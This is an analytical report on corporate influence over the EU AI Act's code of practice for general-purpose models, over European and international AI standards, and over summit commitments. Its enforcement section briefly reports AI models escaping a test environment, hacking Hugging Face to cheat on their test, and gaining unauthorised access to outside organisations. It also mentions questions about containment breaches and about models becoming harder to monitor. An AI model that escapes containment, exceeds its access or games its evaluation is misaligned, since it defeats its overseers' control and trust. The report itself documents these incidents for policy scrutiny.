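The AI Act states the duties of model providers in general terms. All of them must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, a category for the most capable models, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 56 tells the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that help apply them, as Lacourt explains in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The drafting took about ten months:

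1. In September 2024 the Commission appointed the 13 experts to lead four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright. The others covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards against them, and the way companies govern them internally.
2. The experts published a first draft on 14 November. Each group met on its own day the following week, and participants had two weeks to comment in writing, according to *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.
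3. The chairs also held separate workshops with model providers. A second draft followed on 19 December.
4. A third draft came out in March 2025, and participants sent their last comments at the end of that month.
5. The chairs wrote the final version behind closed doors and delivered it on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.
6. By 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had confirmed that the code was adequate.

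The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl in April 2025, reports nearly 400 approved organisations. The two figures may differ because one organisation could send several people.

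The finished code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk.

### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Apple and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

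Companies that refuse to sign the code must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain why these are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. If a company has signed, the AI Office mainly checks whether it follows the code. The office also promised to treat early signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

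### The charge of privileged access

The April 2025 investigation drew on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers that companies had sent to member states. Its main finding about access concerned the workshops for model providers, where invitees could talk directly to the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitees. That implies a little over 30 companies in all, fewer than one in ten of the organisations taking part.

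Everyone else had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. In the meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. The organisers had promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops but never did, according to the investigation's sources. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, and a participant from the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

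The investigation counted invited companies, not workshops, and many of its sources wanted a stricter code, but there is little doubt about the basic facts of access. In Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. His account is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), which mentions the provider workshops alongside the working groups.

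The Commission could have offered a better defence, because the Act itself gives providers priority. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite all providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Office had included civil society without having to. The chairs also needed facts that only the companies had, such as how they test their models before release. That justifies questioning the companies at length, but it does not explain why other participants could not see the minutes.

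In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true of the number of participants.

### The consultants

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS to help run the process. According to the investigation's sources, the three organisations managed relations with participants, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have misled the chairs about the objections.

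Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to companies that the code would cover. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while Wavestone was working on the code. Accenture, which sells AI services and calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

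In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman. They argued that the Commission should have rejected bidders with a vested commercial interest, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). Their complaint named Wavestone and Intellera but not CEPS. The groups said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

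Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest under the EU's rules, but could be a problem politically. Wavestone and Intellera did have a conflict of interest in the broader sense of the term. The direction of the bias is less obvious than the complaint assumes, because Wavestone also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and a stricter code would bring it more of that work. The investigators found no case of a consultant dropping or distorting a comment.

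### Signatures as leverage

By June 2025 critics were more worried about the closing negotiations. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a Commission director, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, a think tank on AI policy. Their article is an opinion piece and does not name a source for the claim of exclusive access.

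Some people in the EU measured the code's success by whether the big companies signed it, so a company could demand changes by threatening not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the text was final. A civil society representative told the April investigation that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the drafters would therefore concede just enough to get them.

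Because the code is voluntary, companies can gain leverage by threatening not to sign, even if they have no vote on the text. This threat is limited because a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, and the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission not to underuse its bargaining power. It is doubtful that companies believed the Commission would write its own rules, since the American government was attacking EU technology rules and threatening tariffs over them.

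The companies also objected to the code's substance. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the second draft revived ideas legislators had already rejected. It said that giving exact parameter counts would create security risks and that reporting every six months would take key staff away from their work. When xAI signed the safety chapter, it called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

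Companies pushed hardest on copyright, and the text clearly moved their way. The industry paper proposed that checks on third-party data be subject to "reasonable efforts". The second draft had required "copyright due diligence" on such data, and the third replaced this with a request that providers "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about it. The companies also had a legal argument, since a code that helps providers comply with copyright law is not supposed to extend that law. Authors' groups replied that creators could not enforce their existing rights without knowing which works a company had used.

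### What changed between the first draft and the final code

Copyright matters a great deal to publishers, but three other provisions matter more for controlling dangerous models.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks named for assessment | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation; plus any others the provider's own analysis identifies |
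| Outside evaluation | Independent experts assess risks and safeguards | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Providers have a process for reporting them to the AI Office | Providers send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### The list of systemic risks

The first draft listed six risks, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The second draft separated systemic risks, which providers had to identify and reduce, from additional risks, which they could choose to consider. It kept large-scale illegal discrimination in the compulsory group. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that it become optional, and the third draft made this change.

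The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or that both copied a trade association's text. Neither had a competitive reason to defend a duty that would have cost them both money.

The order of events supports the claim that lobbying caused the change, but the Act offers another explanation. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Discrimination fits that definition less well than help with designing a pathogen, because even a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate, while only a very capable model could give much help with a pathogen. Corporate Europe Observatory presents the quoted phrase as a loophole in the third draft of the code, along with the condition that a provider must be able to reasonably foresee the risk, but both come from the Act's definition.

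But that definition also covers harm to fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble mentions bias and discrimination among the risks that deserve attention. The Act therefore allowed the chairs to make discrimination an optional risk but did not require them to. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its changes in general terms as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text.

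Pressure from the US government is a third possible cause. The US mission to the EU objected to the code in a letter that became public in late April 2025, too late to explain a change made in March. Vice-President JD Vance's criticism of European AI regulation at the Paris summit in February came early enough to have influenced the change, but it was general and did not single out discrimination. The companies' papers did single it out, so they are the more likely outside influence on this point.

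The final code reversed part of the change. Signatories must now consider several broad types of harm, including harm to fundamental rights, and treat as systemic any risk that their analysis identifies. They must also treat four named risks as systemic whatever the analysis finds. Discrimination is not one of the four, so a provider can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament had expressed "great concern" about the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights. Their protest may have had some effect, because the text moved back towards their position after the American letter.

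The final code also drops automated AI research as a named risk and instead lists it among the capabilities that can lead to other risks, such as loss of control. The April investigation does not quote any company asking for this change.

The public's loss is hard to estimate. The industry paper proposed limiting the list to risks that a provider can reduce in the model itself, and discrimination often depends on how someone else uses the model. The Act's rules for high-risk systems could help, but the EU has postponed many of them. For example, according to Uuk, certain users will not have to assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights until December 2027. The code's lighter treatment of discrimination leaves a gap until then.

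### Outside evaluation

The first draft asked providers to have independent experts assess the systemic risks and the measures against them, according to RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*. The industry paper opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments, saying they could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks, and added that "independent testing should be preferred".

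The final code comes close to that preference. Outside evaluators must test the model, but the provider assesses the overall risk and decides whether it is acceptable. The provider can do without outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search finds no one qualified. If the search fails, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions.

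The companies did not get everything they wanted, since they still have to let outsiders evaluate their models. The Act would have supported a weaker rule, because Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but not to involve outsiders, and the preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". The chairs thus kept a duty that the companies could plausibly have said went beyond the law. A non-profit representative told the April investigation that the industry had pushed back on outside evaluation, but far less than on copyright.

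The exception for failed searches also has an innocent explanation, because few organisations can test the most advanced models. When the AI Office invited experienced evaluators to a workshop in July 2026, it selected only 20 organisations. But the exception could become a loophole if a provider decides for itself who is qualified. The AI Office is therefore developing a way to score evaluators on their skills and their independence from the provider's management, money and operations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The tobacco tracking system has a similar weakness, because manufacturers propose and pay their own auditors.

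The AI Office may also come to expect more than the code's drafters did. The European Commission's November 2026 *Call for participants* announced a January workshop on *embedded evaluation*, in which outsiders get long-term, employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents. Its questions include whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings. Model providers will contribute their views, and their answers could determine how much of a dangerous result becomes public.

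### Serious incidents

The incident reporting requirements became more demanding during drafting. The first draft called for providers to have a process for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. The final code sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Providers must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

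Neither the industry paper nor the lobbying papers quoted by the April investigation opposed the duty to report serious incidents. Article 55 of the Act already requires providers to report them "without undue delay", so companies would have had to challenge the law itself to weaken the duty much. Three of the code's four deadlines also match those the Act sets for high-risk systems.

This makes a general charge of capture hard to support. Companies had better access than others throughout, but the text changed clearly in their favor only on copyright. It changed partly in their favor on discrimination and outside evaluation, and against them on incident reports. They gained most where the Act was vague and they had lobbied hardest. Their influence could explain that pattern, but so could the chairs avoiding requirements that a court might strike down.

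### The first enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the questions covered the security of models, outside evaluators' access to them, and how companies monitor their use. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply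 with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The summary had been required for a year. It is unclear how many of these companies had signed the code.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the full code before their models caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called it the first documented case of its kind. The same summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

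Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 31 July 2026) described the company's own account of how it followed the code. Both companies also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

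Since October, the AI Act's independent scientific panel has contributed to the AI Office's questions to companies. The Commission appointed the panel's members in their personal capacity in June. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had changed as a result. In November the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

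These incidents do not prove that either company broke the code, since a provider can take reasonable precautions and still fail. The Act may not cover them, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Lawyers told the press that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the escapes. If they are right, the gap is in the Act, and a stricter voluntary code could not have closed it.

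Enforcement of the most demanding duties also depends on providers' own declarations, as three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out in an open letter that Uuk summarised in November. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

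### The signatories' part in applying the code

Signatories help interpret the code as well as follow it. Most have joined a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the commitments. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, reports that the taskforce meets at least once a year and may comment on draft guidance and hear from outsiders. The AI Office publishes the list of members and short meeting summaries that leave out commercial secrets.

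Like the provider workshops, the taskforce includes companies and excludes everyone else. This has a practical justification, because a company that misreads a commitment may break it by accident, and the AI Office must still hold its usual public consultations on guidance. But interpretation can make a commitment to "adequate" testing much weaker, and a short summary would not show who proposed the weaker reading.

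The text of July 2025 is still in use. The AI Office has promised to review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. It can also update the code in response to new technology or experience. Any new version needs new signatures, and companies may withdraw at any time, so they could threaten to leave over a stricter version, much as Meta did in 2025. The threat would carry less weight than in 2025, because the AI Office can now inspect and fine companies whether or not they have signed.

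## European and international technical standards for AI

Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which employees of AI companies can write in meetings closed to the public.

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. It left out ETSI, the telecom standards body, whose turnover-weighted voting the EU had just curbed. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, this was reportedly because American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI.

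### One standard from request to publication

The standard on quality management shows how the process works. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring them. The standard that spells out these procedures went through five stages:

1. The Commission's request set out what the standard had to cover. The Commission revised the request in 2025 to match the final text of the Act.
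2. National standards bodies appointed experts to a JTC 21 working group. In a working group, experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for a country.
3. The group agreed unanimously on a draft on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European trade unions' confederation helps to produce.
4. A public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. Anyone could comment through a national body, and the national bodies voted.
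5. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in 2026 as EN 18286, according to the Luxembourg government site Portail Qualité, which still listed the standard on risk management as a draft.

A published standard has no effect under the AI Act until the Commission checks the text and cites it in the Official Journal. By February 2026 it had cited none for the Act. The Commission uses a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which requires, among other things, that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible. The Commission hired the consultancy EY to assess draft standards for earlier laws. It is using its own officials for the AI Act to avoid a conflict of interest, because EY works for AI companies and has people on JTC 21.

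### How a text from SC 42 can enter European law

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have a joint AI committee called SC 42, whose members include the American and Chinese standards bodies. When Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups.

CEN and CENELEC can adopt a finished international standard as a European one. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions of ISO standards, and 81% of CENELEC's were adoptions of IEC standards. They can also run a joint project, in which SC 42 writes the text and the European members vote on it in parallel. Once the Commission cites the European version, products that follow it get the presumption of conformity, regardless of who wrote the text.

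In November 2025 JTC 21 was following SC 42's lead on several drafts, including one on logging. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that an investigator can find out what went wrong. If the international text did not require logs to show when a human operator had overruled the system, and the European members and the Commission overlooked the gap, a provider could leave these events out and still benefit from the presumption of conformity.

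Companies and governments have good reasons to use international standards. A company that sells in many countries saves money by building to one specification, and world trade rules require governments to use international standards where suitable. CEN and CENELEC's agreements with ISO and the IEC also give priority to international work, provided that it meets European legal requirements. The dispute over quality management was about whether the international work met those requirements.

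SC 42 already had a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also editing the matching project at JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there had been "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the standard for the AI Act.

Much of the trouble came from the definition of risk. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a bank's credit software wrongly rejects some disabled applicants, the bank could weigh the cost of lawsuits against the profit from the software under ISO's definition. Under the Act's definition, it has to count the harm to the applicants even if none of them sues.

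JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and keep only what fitted the Act, and the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. If large companies wanted it adopted whole, they failed. But the argument delayed the start of work by more than a year. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that companies had deliberately caused such delays to keep the work at the international level, though no document it cites confirms this.

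SC 42's influence on other standards is harder to judge. More than a third of the standards on JTC 21's list were highly similar to international ones. Six of the seven international standards with a named editor had one from a company. A shared definition of risk could have weakened the law, though a shared text on terminology may do no harm.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee. It added others whom colleagues had named in posts or whose conference profiles mentioned the committee, and found 143 people in total.

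| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM each had four representatives, Amazon had two and Google at least one. The investigation names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

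The count covers 143 experts, but the Commission put the total at more than 200. If the total were exactly 200, companies and consultancies would account for 39% of the experts if none of the 57 missing ones worked for them, and 68% if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who lists their membership online, but consultants have more reason than most to list theirs, because they sell their expertise. The group also could not confirm every person's membership.

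A survey that the committee's task group on inclusiveness began in March 2025 seems to contradict the count. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in the survey. The two results may be compatible, because 62% of the people in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample did not work directly for a company, and a consultant filling in the survey might well have ticked "independent". Outsiders cannot check this, because the results are on a platform that only participants and some officials can use. In January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

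Consultants on JTC 21 do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so a consultant could be speaking for a small software firm or for Google.

### National committees and the same line manager

A company can join the national standards committee in every country where it has an office, and these committees decide how their countries vote on a standard. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled employees of one company defending each other's comments while representing different countries.

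The few national bodies that publish their membership have even fewer people from civil society than JTC 21. They made up two of the 89 members of the British committee and about 4% of the French one. In the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. Formal membership also overstates how many people do the work. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people followed it and at most five wrote the standards.

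Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. These posts give its staff a say in how forcefully to argue for a position and when to raise a doubt, but they do not give the company three votes of its own, because a head of delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed. Microsoft also co-hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November.

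Companies do not always comment when they have the chance. In June 2026 Norway's standards body appealed to businesses to contribute to that summer's consultation on AI standards, and *Roper varsko om viktig høring* (Røise, 2026) reported silence from the country's technology firms. In a small country, a company that sends one well-prepared employee may therefore face little opposition.

### Obstacles for civil society

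Taking part takes a lot of time, in addition to fees and travel. An official of the trade unions' confederation said that collecting its members' feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months just to get access to the documents.

CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal other participants' identities or employers. This may help engineers speak freely, but a consumer advocate who sees one company's employees dominating a meeting cannot tell the public which company it is.

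EU law gives special status to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. They may read working documents, observe technical committees, sit in working groups as experts and comment at both the enquiry and the formal vote, according to CEN and CENELEC (2026). They cannot vote, and they have no automatic place in ISO or IEC committees. When JTC 21 leaves a text to SC 42, they have to find another way to take part and pay to attend a second set of meetings.

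JTC 21 has done more than most committees to include trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses. Its inclusiveness task group, chaired by someone from the trade unions' confederation, has worked since January 2023 and issues a public newsletter on the drafts. ANEC, the consumer group, has experts in every working group and has written a checklist for testing whether a standard protects fundamental rights. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, so large companies do not hold every important post. But small AI providers, like large ones, want compliance to be cheap, so they are unlikely to oppose Microsoft on that question.

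Several civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts. This is plausible, because a working group needs consensus and a persistent objector can win changes. Outsiders can compare the enquiry draft with the published standard, but they cannot tell who proposed what without the earlier drafts and the minutes. The test of movement is therefore much harder to apply here than to the code of practice.

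### Two court rulings on standards as law

Whether the public has a right to those papers depends partly on the legal status of the standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier over crushed stone that swelled under a youth centre and cracked the building. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU's Court of Justice could interpret a text written by a private body. The Court of Justice ruled that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard, monitored the work and published the reference, and products that met the standard benefited from a legal presumption.

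In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which own the copyright and sell the texts. The Court annulled the refusal. It reasoned that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others.

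The Commission holds that this right begins only once a standard is cited, which is defensible because a draft has no legal effects. The public may still have another interest in drafts and minutes, such as seeing which companies shaped a future law.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory brought the issue to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, in case 1974/2025/MIK. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

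In written answers to the group that January, the European Commission (2025) had denied responsibility for what the standards bodies wrote and how they worked. When the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry in September, she asked how this was consistent with *James Elliott*, in which the Court had referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies.

In February 2026 the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work and check the results, but maintained that the technical content was for the standards bodies to decide. Seven of its officials, registered as observers in JTC 21, attended meetings and explained the law but took no part in drafting. The Commission held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, and said that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

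That argument has some force for drafts, which contain much of the text that standards bodies later sell, but it is weak for a list of employers, which nobody would buy in place of a standard. The British, French and Dutch bodies already publish information about who sits on their AI committees, so disclosure is evidently workable.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She gave three main reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it meaningfully reviewed their standards before approving them, and it was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that procedures for writing such important texts should be transparent, and suggested how the Commission could use its existing powers to make them so. Two days later she publicised the outcome under the headline *Commission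 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The decision and the headline are consistent, because an institution can meet its legal duties and still have room to improve. The Ombudsman can investigate only EU institutions, so the decision concerns how the Commission supervised the process, not whether companies steered a standard. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission. Parliament and the member states could go further by adding a duty to publish affiliations to the standardisation law that the Commission proposed in October. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists more representation for smaller companies among the proposal's aims.

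### Late standards and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC were originally due to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the date, and later that year the Commission pressed them for the "long-overdue" texts, as CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports.

In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. The two organizations may publish a standard without the usual formal vote if the vote at the public enquiry is positive. Small groups of "already active experts" were to finish the six most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. Some JTC 21 experts objected, and the chair wrote a plan to address their concerns.

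These shortcuts probably favour large companies, because the people already most active tend to be those whose employers pay for their time. Skipping the formal vote also means that national bodies do not vote again on changes made after the enquiry. The alternative was further delay, which would also have harmed the public.

The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting them some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with a final date by which they would apply regardless. Companies on JTC 21 could have postponed their own duties until that date by prolonging the drafting. Parliament and the Council removed that incentive by fixing the dates at December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Council gave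 final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Companies gained from the postponement, and people whom high-risk systems treat unfairly will wait longer for protection. But the delay probably had causes other than stalling. The committee was translating fundamental rights into technical requirements for the first time, and the Commission revised its request partway through.

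### What standards can settle for frontier models

The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. But the AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models too, and lets providers rely on a code of practice only until such a standard exists. A future standard could therefore replace the code as the main guide to compliance. Company employees might then write the replacement for rules that independent chairs wrote in 2025. Unlike the code, the standard would give providers that follow it a presumption of conformity.

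In late 2025, SC 42 was working on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), a format for reporting AI incidents, and guidance on the risks of generative AI. It also planned to add terms for AI agents to its vocabulary. This work could settle how to describe a test so that another laboratory can repeat it, or what an incident report must contain. An expert on both committees said that lobbying often kept SC 42's texts to recommendations, which cost companies less than requirements. A text containing only recommendations would be of little use to a regulator.

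A standard cannot settle how much danger is acceptable. Suppose a standard requires a company to ask a model 1,000 times for help making a pathogen, and the model refuses every time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 dangerous answers in a million such requests. Engineers can calculate that figure and how many more trials would reduce it, but governments should decide whether it is low enough for release. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna 2023) makes a similar objection to the high-risk standards, arguing that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

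Standards are also slow to write. JTC 21 took about three years from the Commission's first request to publish the quality management standard, while the code's chairs needed ten months. A standard that named particular tests for frontier models could be out of date before the vote. One that required only a sound testing process would last longer, but JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, conceded that focusing on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce.

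Developers could also train a model to pass a published test, as cigarette makers lowered their readings on the ISO smoking machine with ventilated filters. Keeping the whole test secret would conflict with *Public.Resource.Org*, because a cited standard is law that people must be able to read. A workable compromise would be to publish the method and pass mark, and have a public laboratory write new test questions for each model.

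## AI companies in international talks on limiting AI

No binding international limit on frontier AI exists yet, so nobody can show that companies have captured one. There is no text to compare with earlier drafts, as critics of the EU code of practice could do. Critics can apply only the first of the four tests, access. Any further claim is a forecast based on what the companies have done so far at the AI summits, at the United Nations and in domestic politics.

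### Promises at the AI summits

Britain held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

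No later summit has come closer to a limit on AI. But each company sets its own threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it, and faces no penalty for breaking its promise. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by March 2025.

The companies promised less at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where they agreed to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages. Both promises are useful, but neither restrains the companies. Some governments also preferred these subjects. India wanted a summit about development and access to AI, and the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

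After a summer in which AI models broke into outside systems, the American government again turned to the companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

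Like Project Cerberus, the tobacco companies' marketing code, the accord relies on companies to police themselves. The tobacco companies' files showed that they meant their code to pre-empt a treaty. No such documents have emerged about the accord, which mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

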